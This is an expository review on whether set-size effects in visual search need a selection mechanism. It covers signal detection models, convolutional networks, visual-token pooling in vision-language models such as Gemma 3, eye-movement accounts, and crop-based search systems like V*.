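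He then fitted three models to the results. In the serial model, the observer processes $k$ items perfectly in each display and has to guess if the target is not among them:

$$P_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{k}{2N} \quad \text{for } N \ge k$$

The best fit was $k=4$, which implies perfect accuracy with 4 items and 67% with 12. Accuracy declined more gradually than that, and Eckstein rejected this model for all three observers. The noise model fitted the conjunction and both matching feature searches together, with only two adjustable numbers, the $d'$ for contrast and the $d'$ for orientation. A hybrid model combined noise with a serial limit. For two observers, its best fit let the serial stage handle all 12 items, so the limit had no effect. For the third, it handled 11, which did not improve the fit significantly.

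One of the three observers was Eckstein himself. Two later results fit the noise model less neatly. Eckstein and colleagues analysed another experiment with ellipses, in which $d'$ should have been twice as large when the target differed from every distractor in both features as in a conjunction search. The average ratio was 2.13, but individual values ran from 1.7 to 2.8. A version of the noise model with a single $d'$ for all conditions failed for one of the three people, while the serial model failed for all three. More than a decade after Eckstein's first experiment, a group that included Wolfe still reported evidence of a capacity limit, in *Signal detection evidence for limited capacity in visual search* (2011).

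Eckstein himself mentions that set-size effects are larger than noise predicts in letter search, judgements about the arrangement of points, and tasks involving memory. This matters for the red T because ellipses that differ in contrast and tilt are a simpler case than Ts and Ls. The evidence for the noise account is strongest for targets that differ from distractors in basic features or combinations of them, and weaker for targets that differ in how their strokes are arranged.

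The noise model can fit even when people use attention. Eckstein's observers had to ignore the ellipses outside the boxes, and he points out that if they had been unable to do so, accuracy would have been the same for 4 boxes as for 12. It was not, so they did select. Selection determined which items entered the comparison, and noise among those items produced the set-size effect.

All these experiments measured accuracy. To predict response times, the theory needs further assumptions about how evidence builds up and when the observer stops. Verghese describes a model by Palmer and McLean in which noisy evidence about all items accumulates in parallel. It predicted the trends in response time when people kept their error rate near 10%. Most studies of response time do not hold errors constant, so their results are harder to compare with the model's predictions. The lack of a response-time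 prediction hardly matters for a vision-language model that answers in one forward pass, but for one that writes out its reasoning, a theory of accuracy does not predict how many tokens it should write.

### Networks without a selection module

A neural network is a stricter test than signal detection theory of whether a set-size effect can arise without a selection module, because it has to compute from pixels the numbers that the theory assumes. The studies so far mostly used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture in each layer. These networks are older and simpler than vision-language models and usually have no attention heads, so the studies can show what is possible but not what happens inside GPT-4o.

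In *Capacity limitations of visual search in deep convolutional neural network* (2017), Põder started with AlexNet, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. He replaced its final layer with one that answered "target present" or "target absent", and trained only that layer on the search displays. Each display held 1, 2, 4 or 8 items, and the target differed from the others in brightness, colour, length or orientation, or was a T rotated differently from the others. Accuracy fell with set size in every task. Unlike people, the network had no special difficulty with the Ts, and the set-size effects were about the same for all five kinds of target.

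Põder also fitted a signal detection model with a capacity parameter, which is 0 if the precision of each item does not depend on set size and 1 if the noise variance grows in proportion to the number of items. The network's values were between 0.54 and 0.64. If the parameter works as an exponent, so that the variance grows as $N^{0.6}$, then $d'$ at 8 items is only slightly more than half its value for a single item. Noise and the maximum rule alone do not explain this loss of precision.

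The final layer computes a weighted sum of features of the entire picture, so it cannot pick the largest response among the items unless earlier layers have kept the items apart. Those earlier layers had learned to classify photographs. This could explain the result even if the network as a whole has enough capacity. Põder says the network could learn the tasks much better if the lower layers were free to change.

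In *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks*, Nicholson and Prinz (2022) tested that possibility with AlexNet and three other convolutional networks. They trained the networks on photographs, faces or X-ray images, then froze the layers that extract features and trained the rest on simple search displays. These networks showed set-size effects, but networks that learned the search task from scratch did not. The set-size effect therefore came from features learned for another purpose rather than from the architecture.

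Nicholson and Prinz had suspected that set-size effects arose because artificial search displays look so different from the photographs used in training. But networks trained on photographs also showed set-size effects when they searched for objects in a different set of photographs, so this mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. Nicholson and Prinz also tested object detectors, networks with extra components that propose a box around each candidate object. The detectors' accuracy stayed near perfect at all set sizes. This fits the idea that selection remedies set-size effects, but the detectors were also trained differently from the classifiers, so the boxes may not fully explain the improvement.

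A later comparison gave results closer to the pure noise account. Soni, Srivastava and Eckstein (2024), in *Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks to Traditional Models of Covert Attention*, compared a five-layer network trained on the search task and a larger network pretrained on photographs with several mathematical models. They first adjusted the feature searches to be equally hard for all the models. Both networks had set-size effects similar to those of the models with unlimited capacity and smaller than those of the models with a capacity limit or serial attention. Their accuracy also fell less from feature to conjunction search than that of the signal detection model with independent features. This may be because a network can learn filters for the combination itself, such as one for bright tilted lines, and so does not have to add two separate noisy responses.

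This disagrees with Põder's finding of a moderate capacity limit in a pretrained network. The two studies used different networks and tasks, and Soni and colleagues presented theirs as a conference poster, so it is too early to say that convolutional networks in general behave like the model with constant $d'$. Both results indicate that a set-size effect does not require a selection module.

### Where d-prime comes from

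Saying that a search is hard because $d'$ is low does not explain why $d'$ is low. The theory takes $d'$ as given and applies equally well whether two items are hard to distinguish because they are small, share features or are unlike anything the observer has often seen. It is still testable, because a $d'$ estimated at one set size has to predict accuracy at the others.

Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021) show in *Visual Search Asymmetry* that training images partly explain search asymmetry. Search is asymmetric when finding A among Bs is easier than finding B among As. People find a curved line among straight lines more easily than the reverse. Their model, built on a convolutional network trained on photographs, reproduced the direction of the human asymmetry in five of six experiments without training on search.

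The model that Gupta and colleagues tested does use selection. It maps how well each place matches the target, moves its gaze to the highest peak and never returns to a place it has visited. One of the experiments used discs shaded in different directions, which people find easier to tell apart when the shading runs vertically. When Gupta and colleagues retrained the network on photographs turned by 90 degrees, this asymmetry reversed. When they trained it on handwritten digits instead, the asymmetry disappeared. The selection routine was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the features the network had learned.

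Verghese describes another possible source of asymmetry within signal detection theory. If tilted lines produce more variable responses than vertical ones, a display of tilted lines will more often contain one that is mistaken for the target. A vertical line among tilted lines is then harder to find than a tilted line among vertical ones, even if the average difference in response between the two kinds of line is the same in both searches.

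Selection can also raise $d'$ itself. In Verghese's account, attention may strengthen the response to an item or make it more specific to the target. If attention multiplies both the mean response and the variance by $k$, $d'$ rises by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. A fourfold boost would then raise $d'$ from 2 to 4 and, at 64 items, accuracy from 60% to 89%. An observer who boosts items in this way would produce the same accuracy curve as one who simply sees them more clearly.

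A network can learn attention-like behavior without a built-in attention mechanism. Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2024), in *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, trained small networks to detect targets in noisy images. In one task, a cue showed where the target was likely to appear. People are more accurate at the cued location even when they don't move their eyes, and psychologists usually attribute this to attention. The networks showed the same advantage. According to a preprint of the work, they also showed set-size effects in search and an advantage when the surroundings predicted the target's location.

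An ideal observer that simply makes the best use of the available information has this advantage too. Let $x_i$ be the response at place $i$ and $\pi_i$ the probability that a target, if there is one, is at that place. If half the displays contain a target, the best rule is to answer "present" when

$$\sum_i \pi_i \, e^{\,d'x_i - d'^2/2} > 1$$

With two places and a cue that is right 80% of the time, the observer gives evidence from the cued place four times the weight of equally strong evidence from the other. The observer will therefore detect more targets at the cued place, even though $d'$ is the same at both. Srivastava and colleagues found that their networks' cueing effects were similar to an ideal observer's, and argued that such effects may emerge from training for accuracy, without limited attentional resources.

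Whether such weighting counts as selection depends on the definition. Wolfe's definition refers to what passes through a bottleneck, which the ideal observer lacks. But the network had learned to give one location more influence on its answer than another, depending on the cue, which is close to what one would look for in a vision-language model that had learned selection. In a follow-up, *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks* (2025), the same group looked for the units responsible. According to a commentary by Chapman and Denison (2025), the group characterised all 1.8 million units across ten separately trained networks, each with three convolutional layers and two further layers.

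As well as units that the cue excited, the group found units that it inhibited, units that added up information from different locations and units that contrasted one location with another. They then found the same kinds of cells in existing recordings from the mouse superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain, including three that nobody had reported there before. The networks therefore had an organised way of using the cue that nobody had built in, although their behaviour alone could have been explained by a simple rule applied to noisy evidence. A vision-language model whose accuracy follows the maximum rule could likewise contain attention heads that select the target.

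## Resolution lost when the image is encoded

A low $d'$ may result from detail lost before the image reaches the language model. Resizing the image, cutting it into patches and merging neighbouring patches can each cause this loss. If the visual tokens no longer distinguish a red T from a red L, selecting the right token afterwards will not help.

Lost detail can produce a set-size effect in two ways. It may blur every letter equally at all set sizes, in which case $d'$ is low but constant and accuracy falls with set size because of the maximum rule. Or the loss may get worse as letters are added, because the number of visual tokens is fixed and more letters have to share a token, so $d'$ itself falls. Describing this as fewer tokens per item is slightly misleading, because most tokens in a sparse display hold only background and add nothing to the encoding of a letter.

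### The Delft displays in Gemma 3

Gemma 3 27B is the one open model of the three in the Delft study, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes its encoder. Every image enters at 896 × 896 pixels. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder divides the image into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. Average pooling then replaces each 4 × 4 block of patch vectors with its mean, which leaves 16 × 16 = 256 visual tokens.

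The Delft images measured 1920 × 1080 pixels. Making them square squeezes the width to 47% and the height to 83%, so a square with sides of 49 pixels turns into an upright rectangle of about 23 × 41 pixels, and a circle into an ellipse. Each visual token stands for 120 × 67.5 pixels of the original image, and the share of a token's area that one square could fill is

$$\frac{49^2}{120 \times 67.5} = \frac{2401}{8100} \approx 0.30$$

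Few squares fall neatly inside one token. A square in a random position overlaps, on average,

$$\left(1+\frac{49}{120}\right)\left(1+\frac{49}{67.5}\right) \approx 2.4$$

tokens. If all items were squares spread over the whole picture, the average token would overlap 0.04 items in a display of 4, 0.3 in a display of 32 and 2.4 in a display of 256. Zhang and colleagues confined the items to a central area, so the real displays were more crowded than this, and 256 items outnumbered the tokens they occupied. A target among 3 distractors seldom shares a token with anything, while a target among 255 almost always does.

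These figures hold only if the model encoded the picture in one piece. Gemma 3 has an optional routine, Pan & Scan, that cuts an image into equal tiles and encodes each one at 896 × 896. Google DeepMind added it because squeezing wide or very large images led to unreadable text and "small objects disappearing". Zhang and colleagues do not report whether it was on. If it had split the picture into a left and a right half, each token would cover 60 × 67.5 pixels, and a square would fill 59% of that area. The figures also don't apply to the two Gemini models, whose error rates the study averaged with Gemma's.

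Even without tiling, a square that fills less than a third of a token may survive encoding. The encoder first processes finer patches, each covering about 30 × 17 pixels of the original, so a square has the area of nearly five patches. Because the patches exchange information in the encoder's layers, their vectors can already represent a yellow square before the pooling step averages them. Averaging these vectors also loses less than averaging pixels would, since a long vector can hold information about several things at once.

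Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, tested how much one token can hold by forcing an object or a piece of text into a single patch. They found that the token could carry the object's identity, colour and shape, and the forms of letters. Representing two neighbouring objects separately within one token is harder, and this test does not show that a token can do it. They also found that about 40% of the visual tokens in the models they studied carried nothing specific to the image, and that removing them did no harm. The number of tokens per item is therefore a crude measure of capacity.

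### Size, spacing and number

In the Delft displays, the items stayed the same size as their number rose from 4 to 256, but they moved closer together. A fall in accuracy could therefore come from the number of items or their spacing. *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with the same ambiguity. The models had to read a three-digit number in the centre of an image, with 0 to 9 other numbers at random positions around it. The font size stayed fixed within each comparison, and reading became harder as numbers were added. But each added number was also likely to reduce the distance between the central number and its nearest neighbour.

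Spacing affects accuracy when the number of items stays the same. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) drew a red oval around one letter of a word and asked models which letter it was. When they put three spaces between neighbouring letters, accuracy rose by 21 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 13 for GPT-4o. When the models were wrong, they often named a letter next to the circled one.

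In two other tasks, judging whether two circles overlap and counting the intersections of two lines, the same group varied the size of the whole image from 384 to more than 1,100 pixels, and accuracy hardly changed. This is weak evidence against a resolution limit because the shapes grew with the canvas, so a model that resizes every image to a standard size would receive almost the same picture each time. For GPT-4o, the group let OpenAI's system choose whether to represent the whole image with 85 tokens or add another 170 for every tile of 512 × 512 pixels. The pixel size of a test image therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much detail reaches the language model.

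An experimenter could isolate the effect of set size by keeping the items' size and spacing fixed and letting the display cover more of the canvas as items are added. The canvas would have to stay the same size, or the software would shrink the items again. This design is awkward with people, who see less sharply away from the point of gaze, but it suits the Delft models, whose errors hardly depended on the target's position. Eckstein's boxes are another option, since they changed the number of relevant ellipses without moving any. If accuracy fell with set size in either design, crowding within tokens could not be the cause, but blur that affects every item equally still could be.

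### Changing the resolution or the number of tokens

Google DeepMind trained small Gemma models with encoders that took images of 256, 448 or 896 pixels a side, but each encoder passed the same number of tokens, 256, to the language model. As resolution increased, scores rose from 31.9 to 45.4 to 59.8 on questions about scanned documents, and from 44.1 to 53.5 to 58.0 on questions about text in photographs. A good part of the extra detail therefore survived pooling, which is the main reason not to treat one token as one coarse pixel.

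Some detail was still missing at 896 pixels. Pan & Scan tiling raised the pre-trained 27B model's score on infographics from 59.4 to 76.4. Tiling adds tokens as well as detail, so this result does not show which of them caused the gain.

*Magic-MM-Embedding* (2026) instead varied the number of tokens. Four versions of a 2-billion-parameter model passed 36, 64, 100 or 144 tokens per image tile to the language model, and all averaged about 85.5 on a benchmark whose 14 subtasks include counting, position and colour. All four also beat the original model, but they had received extra training, so comparing them with each other is more informative. Their similar scores show that a model can be trained to represent ordinary picture content with few tokens, although an average over such varied tasks could hide a loss on crowded displays.

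Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested whether the information survived encoding. For two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B and Phi-3.5, they averaged the encoder's output over all image patches, a much heavier pooling than Gemma 3's, and trained a linear classifier on the result. The classifier was at least 99.47% correct on both the circle task and the line task. The full models scored 73% and 84% on the circles, where chance is 50%, and 33% and 38% on the lines, where chance is 33%. The language models failed to use information that the encoders had kept.

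Those pictures contained only two circles or two lines, and the classifier had thousands of labelled examples to learn from, so the result may not hold for a red T among 31 other letters. A comparison between two LLaVA-OneVision models supports the same conclusion. Both use the same type of encoder, but the one with a 72-billion-parameter language model was much better at naming the circled letter than the one with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. Poor performance on small, crowded letters can therefore arise after the image is encoded.

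None of these experiments used search displays, but two recent papers describe what a good search experiment would need. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor to Gemma 3 whose cap on visual tokens per image can be set to 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120. If the tokens covered a Delft image evenly, a yellow square would have 8% of the area of one token at the lowest setting and 130% at the highest. A set-size effect that comes from items sharing tokens should therefore be much smaller at the highest setting.

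More tokens might also help just by letting the model do more computation. *Loud and Clear* (2026), a study of question answering from document pages, controls for this by comparing larger page images with repeated pages and with added blank images, all at the same number of tokens. Only the larger images contain more detail. The same comparison would work for search displays.

### Wick's blur control

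Wick directly tested the effect of lost resolution on a search task. A crowded conjunction display contains more small letters, so a model might write more reasoning because the letters are hard to make out rather than because it is searching. Wick therefore kept the layouts of 16 and 32 letters fixed and blurred the strokes by shrinking each image and enlarging it back to its original size, which left the colours and positions unchanged.

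Accuracy held at every level of blur for both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even when the letters were smears only a few pixels across. In the feature search, where colour is enough to find the target, reasoning length stayed flat. In the conjunction search with 32 letters, GPT-5.5's reasoning length followed a shallow U. It was shortest at intermediate detail, rose again at the blurriest level, and was at least as long for crisp displays as for mildly blurred ones. Wick concludes that the reasoning on a normal conjunction display is mainly "genuine search", and that very poor images require some extra. Claude wrote too few reasoning tokens to show a meaningful trend, so Wick presents this as a result about one model.

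There are other reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. If a model can still find a red T among smears, the blur has not removed the information that separates T from L. An upright L leaves its upper right quarter empty, whereas the bar of an upright T crosses both upper quarters. A grid of two by two pixels is enough to record that difference. The crucial cue may therefore be coarse, in which case removing only fine strokes would leave the letters about as hard to tell apart as before. Wick also does not give a separate false-alarm rate for the blurred displays, which matters because a model that answered "yes" to every blurred display would find every target too.

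Blurring the input also indirectly tests what the encoder loses. If GPT-5.5's encoder already discards the fine strokes of small letters, mild blur would remove only what the encoder would discard anyway, and the amount of reasoning would not change until the blur removed more than that. Wick found this pattern, apart from the slight dip in the middle. Making the letters larger would be more informative, since it would show whether reasoning gets shorter when the encoder has more detail to use.

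The curve reported for the control also shows the amount of reasoning only at 32 letters, which is not enough to measure the search slope. If poor detail contributed to the slope, blur should widen the gap in reasoning between 16 and 32 letters. Wick's displays would allow that comparison.

*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason not to treat long reasoning as a sign of search. Adding one to four distracting objects to an image lowered accuracy but did not make the reasoning much longer. Adding irrelevant sentences to the question lowered accuracy on geometry problems and did lengthen the reasoning, although it gave the models nothing more to search in the image. The paper tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on object classification and geometry problems, so GPT-5.5 may well behave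 differently on letters.

Wick's control rules out the simplest version of the resolution account for the two strongest models tested, because they could find the target among 32 letters without crisp strokes. It does not show whether GPT-5.5's extra reasoning comes from checking letters one by one, from noise, or from interference between similar letters.

### Colour, shape and their combination

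Lost resolution should affect fine shape much more than colour. A blurred yellow patch on a blue background still looks yellowish, but blurring can obscure the outline that shows whether it was a square or a circle. In the Delft images the two shapes had almost the same area, 2,401 and 2,463 square pixels, so the amount of yellow does not distinguish them. A corner of the square projects beyond the circle by less than 5 pixels in each direction, which shrinks to about 2 × 4 pixels when Gemma 3 resizes the image. Colour searches stay accurate up to 256 items, as lost resolution would predict.

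The models were nevertheless good at finding a yellow square among yellow circles, even in large displays, so they must have received enough detail about shape, at least when all the items were yellow. They made far more errors in the plain conjunction search, which used the same yellow square at the same size and density but replaced about half of the yellow circles with blue squares. Telling a square from a circle takes the same detail in both searches. Dahou and colleagues also found that scores for an odd shape in photographs stayed fairly stable as distractors increased, although Qwen2-VL-72B's average over all features fell from 44.5 to 37.4.

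The texture search is another problem for the simple account. The speckles covered only a sixth of each distractor's surface. If encoding had erased them, every square would have looked plain, and the models should have reported targets that were not there. Instead, they tended to miss targets. These misses would make more sense if speckles from neighbouring squares spilled into the token that contained the target.

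Lost detail also cannot explain why adding blue circles made the Delft conjunction search harder for the models, since the two displays had the same number of items at the same size. It cannot explain all of GPT-4o's errors in the digit search either. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 57% to 83%, and training cannot restore detail that resizing has removed, so the resized picture still contained the answer at least 83% of the time.

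Pooling could still cause trouble with conjunctions in particular, without losing either colour or shape. Suppose the encoder represents each item as the sum of a colour vector $c$ and a shape vector $s$, and two items share a token. Then

$$\frac{(c_{yellow}+s_{circle})+(c_{blue}+s_{square})}{2} = \frac{(c_{yellow}+s_{square})+(c_{blue}+s_{circle})}{2}$$

Only the pair on the right contains the target, but both pairs produce the same token. A search for a unique colour or shape would be unaffected, because either feature is still visible in the average. In a crowded display of yellow circles and blue squares, many tokens would contain both yellow and square, and a model would often report a yellow square that is not there, which is the error the Delft models made.

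The layers of a real encoder, however, can form a separate feature for yellow squares before pooling, and that feature would survive the averaging. If pooling is responsible, false reports should become more common when a yellow circle and a blue square fall into the same token, and less common when the display is shifted by half a token so that they fall into different ones. If the false reports depend only on which objects are in the picture, the colours and shapes must be mixed up somewhere else.

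## Viewing: eye movements, crops and added search modules

A person who cannot tell a small T from an L at the edge of a display can look directly at the letter. Eye movements take time, and crowded displays require more of them, so they can produce a search slope even if the person doesn't check the letters one at a time. Some vision-language systems do something similar by cropping and enlarging part of an image before they answer. In both cases, it is hard to separate the benefit of choosing where to look from the benefit of seeing that place better.

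### The functional viewing field

Hulleman and Olivers (2015), in *The impending demise of the item in visual search*, propose that theories of search should use fixations, the pauses between eye movements, as their basic unit instead of items. During a fixation, people process in parallel everything within the functional viewing field, the region around the point of gaze where they can tell whether the target is present. This field is smaller when the target looks more like the distractors, so a harder discrimination requires more fixations and the search takes longer.

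Suppose that the field covers $k$ items, that each fixation lasts 250 ms, and that successive fields never overlap. Covering all $N$ items then takes

$$T = 250\ \text{ms} \times \left\lceil \frac{N}{k} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 32 items, a field of 1 item gives 8 seconds, a field of 8 gives 1 second, and a field of 32 gives 0.25 seconds. With a field of 8, search time rises by about 31 ms per item, a typical slope for a T among Ls, although no single item takes 31 ms to process. With a field of 32, the slope is zero for any display of up to 32 items.

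This removes an old objection to eye movements. *Covert-attention shifting superseded* (Kieras and Meyer, 2026) recounts that many researchers dismissed eye movements as an explanation because a fixation lasts about 250 ms, while search slopes are usually between 0 and 90 ms per item. The objection assumes that each fixation covers only one item.

*Medium versus difficult visual search* (Hulleman, Lund and Skarratt, 2019) describes two more rules in the full framework. People remember the last four areas they looked at and avoid them, and they answer "absent" once they have covered at least 85% of the display. Hulleman and Olivers simulated three searches, changing only the size of the field. A field of up to 30 items worked best for finding a tilted line among vertical ones, and a field of up to 7 worked best for a T among Ls. For a pair of squares, one large and one small, among rotated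 copies of the pair, the best field was a single item.

The simulations reproduced the main patterns in response times and errors, including that response times vary more when the target is absent in the two easier searches, but more when it is present in the hardest. In the hardest search, the field covers only one item, so people check items one at a time. They may find the target early or late, but always have to cover most of the display before answering "absent". Item-by-item search is therefore one extreme of the framework. Hulleman and Olivers chose the field sizes to suit the searches they wanted to explain, so measuring the field independently would be a stronger test.

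### Peripheral vision and the reply from Guided Search

Ruth Rosenholtz's lab explains the limits of peripheral vision in *Demystifying visual awareness*. In its account, peripheral vision keeps summary statistics of local regions, which grow with distance from the point of gaze. *Challenges to pooling models of crowding* describes the lab's Texture Tiling Model, which first measures edges at several orientations and scales, then calculates how these measurements occur together and averages the results over each region. If a region with a T and several Ls has nearly the same averages as one with only Ls, a person has to move their gaze closer to tell them apart. Gemma 3's pooling also averages over regions, but its regions are all the same size, whereas a person can move their gaze to get a finer view of a particular letter.

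Kieras and Meyer tested whether such limits are enough to explain search times. Their simulations combine vision that worsens away from the point of gaze, eye movements, and explicit rules for where to look next and when to answer. They do not include covert attention, which is shifting attention without moving the eyes. The simulations closely fitted both response times and error rates for three searches with 3 to 18 items: a digital 2 among 5s, a red vertical bar among green ones, and a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical bars. The data come from Wolfe's group, and Wick probably uses the last set as a human benchmark. If so, the human slopes in that comparison can be explained without covert attention.

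A close fit shows only that a mechanism could produce the data. Wolfe's group had told people to keep their eyes on a central point, so the explanation works only if they often failed to. Kieras and Meyer point to studies in which search time rose with the number of recorded eye movements. But eye movements cannot explain every set-size effect in people, because Eckstein found one in displays too brief for anyone to move their eyes.

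Wolfe agrees that eye movements matter but rejects the proposal to do without items. In the 2021 version of Guided Search, he distinguishes the area where a person can identify the target, the area where the eyes may move next, and the area where attention can select an item without an eye movement. Someone looking for a red T may notice a cluster of red letters without being able to tell which are Ts. Colour can still guide the eyes there, and attention then selects several letters in turn during the next fixation. At Wolfe's rate of about 20 items per second, attention would select 5 items in a 250 ms fixation. This is close to the 7 items that Hulleman and Olivers assume are processed in parallel, so search slopes alone will hardly distinguish the two accounts.

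*Evaluating the contributions of top-down and bottom-up processing on eye movements* recommends combining viewing fields with an analysis of the items inside them. Its displays let people get most of the information they needed in fewer than three fixations, but search time still rose logarithmically with the number of items. The number of items also affected whether the first fixation landed on the target.

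Even the accounts without covert attention retain selection in Wolfe's functional sense, because where the eyes go next determines which letters a person sees in detail. Hulleman and Olivers, and Kieras and Meyer, leave out only a further stage that selects items within a fixation.

### A model without a fovea

A standard vision-language model receives the whole image at once. Its encoder samples every part at the same resolution, and it has no fovea, the small central area of the retina where vision is sharpest. Its set-size effect therefore cannot come from blurred vision away from the point of gaze. In Hulleman and Olivers's terms, a forward pass resembles a single fixation with a viewing field that covers the entire display. This comparison fits the fixed length of the pass but does not explain why accuracy falls as letters are added.

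People and models can even reach similar accuracy for different reasons. In the Cambridge group's single-colour digit search, people saw each display for 3 seconds, long enough for about 12 fixations. Suppose they could check $m$ digits in that time without error and otherwise had to guess one of the four quadrants. If set sizes were spread evenly up to 100, their average accuracy would be about

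$$A = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{m}{100}\left(1+\ln\frac{100}{m}\right)$$

With $m = 20$ this gives 64%, which is what people scored. Running out of time could account for their errors, though fitting one number to one result does not prove that they searched this way. GPT-4o scored 56% on the same task with no such limit on viewing time. Its accuracy also fell as digits were added, but its errors must have another cause.

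### Foveated models

Researchers can simulate a fovea by blurring the image everywhere except around a point that the model has to choose. Comparing the model's behaviour with and without the blur would show how much of that behaviour comes from the viewing limit.

In *Why We Look Where We Look*, Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026) added a small network to a compact vision-language model that describes photographs. The network uses the model's visual features to map possible fixation points and picks the next one. Each new fixation sharpens another part of the blurred picture. During training, the network earned a higher reward the closer the description came to the model's description of the fully sharp image. The researchers adjusted the blur so that the model's descriptions were about as accurate as people's when both used the same fixations.

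They then compared four of the model's fixations per picture with the eye movements of 50 people, who looked at 147 photographs for 2 seconds each with no particular task. Although the network had never trained on human eye movements, its fixations landed mostly on people, text and objects that someone in the picture was holding or looking at, as the viewers' did. The match got worse when the researchers made the blur much weaker or much stronger, and when they trained the network to find the smallest object or to classify the scene.

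These results show that a viewing limit can make it worthwhile for a model to learn where to look. With a fully sharp image, the description would already match its reference, so moving the gaze would gain nothing. However, the researchers built the mechanism for choosing a fixation into the model, and training determined only which locations it selected. They also did not vary the number of items, so the experiment does not show how much a fovea would add to a set-size effect.

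*Feature-Based Language Guidance Facilitates Visual Search in Humans* (Madinei, Shehabi and Eckstein, 2026), a conference abstract, comes closer to the standard search task. Six people and a foveated model decided whether a described object was present among five objects of the same kind. Some descriptions named only a detail that is hard to see in peripheral vision, such as "clock with time 5:54". Others added a feature that is visible further from the point of gaze, such as "star-shaped clock with time 5:54".

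The researchers measured detection by the probability that a picture with the target receives a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The added feature raised this probability from 0.74 to 0.89 for people and from 0.55 to 0.75 for the model. It also reduced the distance between the target and the nearest fixation, from 3.0 to 1.9 degrees of visual angle for people and from 3.1 to 2.4 for the model. This fits Wolfe's view that features visible in the periphery guide the eyes.

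The extra words also make the target easier to recognise once it is in view, so better guidance may not explain the whole gain. Madinei and colleagues report no comparison with the same model viewing the pictures at full sharpness. If the words helped that model just as much, the fovea would not explain the gain. Every picture contained five objects, so the experiment also could not measure a search slope.

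### V∗ and its separate search model

Engineers have added selection to vision-language models mainly so that they can find small details in large photographs. Wu and Xie, in *V∗*, built an early and influential system of this kind from two models. One answers questions, and the other, also based on a vision-language model but with extra components for locating objects, searches the image. For a question about the colour of a glass, the system works as follows:

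1. The answering model receives the whole picture, reduced to 224 × 224 pixels. If it cannot see enough to answer, it lists the objects it needs, in this case the glass.
2. The search model tries to locate the glass directly. It produces coordinates with a confidence score and a heatmap of places where the glass might be.
3. If the confidence is too low, the system uses the heatmap to decide where to look. If the heatmap has no clear peak either, the system asks the search model where a glass is likely to be. The answer might be "on the dining table", and the search model then makes a heatmap for the table.
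4. The system divides the picture into smaller parts, ranks them by the heatmap and examines the most promising part first. It repeats the process within each part until it finds the glass or the parts become too small.
5. It crops the area around the glass, enlarges or shrinks the crop to 224 × 224 pixels, and gives it to the answering model with its coordinates, the question and the original picture.

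This is clearly a selection module, and its heatmap has much the same function as the priority map in Guided Search. Wu and Xie tested it on V∗Bench, which has 191 photographs averaging 2246 × 1582 pixels, with questions about an object's attributes or the positions of two objects. The system answered 75.4% correctly, compared with 55.0% for GPT-4V in October 2023 and 99.0% for people. The table shows how the source of the crops affected the percentage of correct answers. The first row is for the same type of answering model, trained on the same data but without crops.

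| Source of crops | Attributes | Positions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| GroundingDINO, an object detector | 62.6 | 61.8 | 62.3 |
| OWL-ViT, another object detector | 60.9 | 65.8 | 62.8 |
| V∗ search | 74.8 | 76.3 | 75.4 |
| Random guessing | 26.7 | 50.0 | 36.0 |

Crops from an ordinary detector gave more than half of the total 30-point gain. The further gain from V∗ shows that a better way of finding the object helps. But every version with crops both chose a region and enlarged it, so the table cannot show what either change would do alone.

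Wu and Xie also compared search orders, counting only targets that the system eventually found. V∗ took 4.65 steps on average, compared with 6.62 for the best fixed order and 7.18 or 8.94 for random orders. Guidance therefore shortened the search, but this comparison did not measure answer accuracy. A slower search that found the same object could give the answering model the same crop.

In a separate test, the researchers turned records of human fixations into heatmaps and used them to guide the algorithm. It needed 2.52 or 2.70 steps, depending on how much weight later fixations received, compared with 2.80 for V∗ using its own heatmaps. The human heatmaps and V∗'s heatmaps therefore guide this algorithm about equally well, but this does not show that V∗ searches in the same order as a person.

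Lost resolution is a large part of the problem on V∗Bench. When a picture 2,246 pixels wide shrinks to 224, an object 100 pixels wide shrinks to 10, which is narrower than one of the encoder's patches. A tight square crop of the same object fills the encoder's grid of 16 × 16 patches. LLaVA-1.5, which has no search routine, scored 43.5% on the attribute questions, compared with 23.5% for the original LLaVA. Wu and Xie attribute part of this gain to a higher-resolution encoder. The search module made little difference on several benchmarks about more prominent objects, and scores fell slightly on two of them.

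### Models that crop as they reason

Later systems don't use a separate search model. DeepEyes and Mini-o3, both from 2025, learned through reinforcement learning to request crops while they reason. The model outputs the coordinates of a region, software returns an enlarged view, and the model continues with both images in its context. Mini-o3 can repeat this for tens of rounds when a target is hard to find.

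In these systems, the model learns to choose the region, and a module added by engineers enlarges it. Search can take more computation as the display grows, because every crop adds tokens and forward passes. This makes the systems more like a person moving their eyes than a model that answers in one pass, so their success does not show how the one-pass model fails.

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) reports that models often attend to the right part of a picture even when they give the wrong answer, and that enlarging that part improves their answers. If a model already gives the right region high attention weights, poor selection is an unlikely reason for its error. The tokens from that region may instead hold too little detail. Attention weights alone are weak evidence, but missing detail would also explain why enlarging the region helps.

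### What a crop changes

Cropping simultaneously selects a region, shows the objects there at higher resolution, and removes objects outside it that could be mistaken for the target. In most systems, it also gives the model more visual tokens and a second chance to process that region. V∗ also supplies the coordinates in words.

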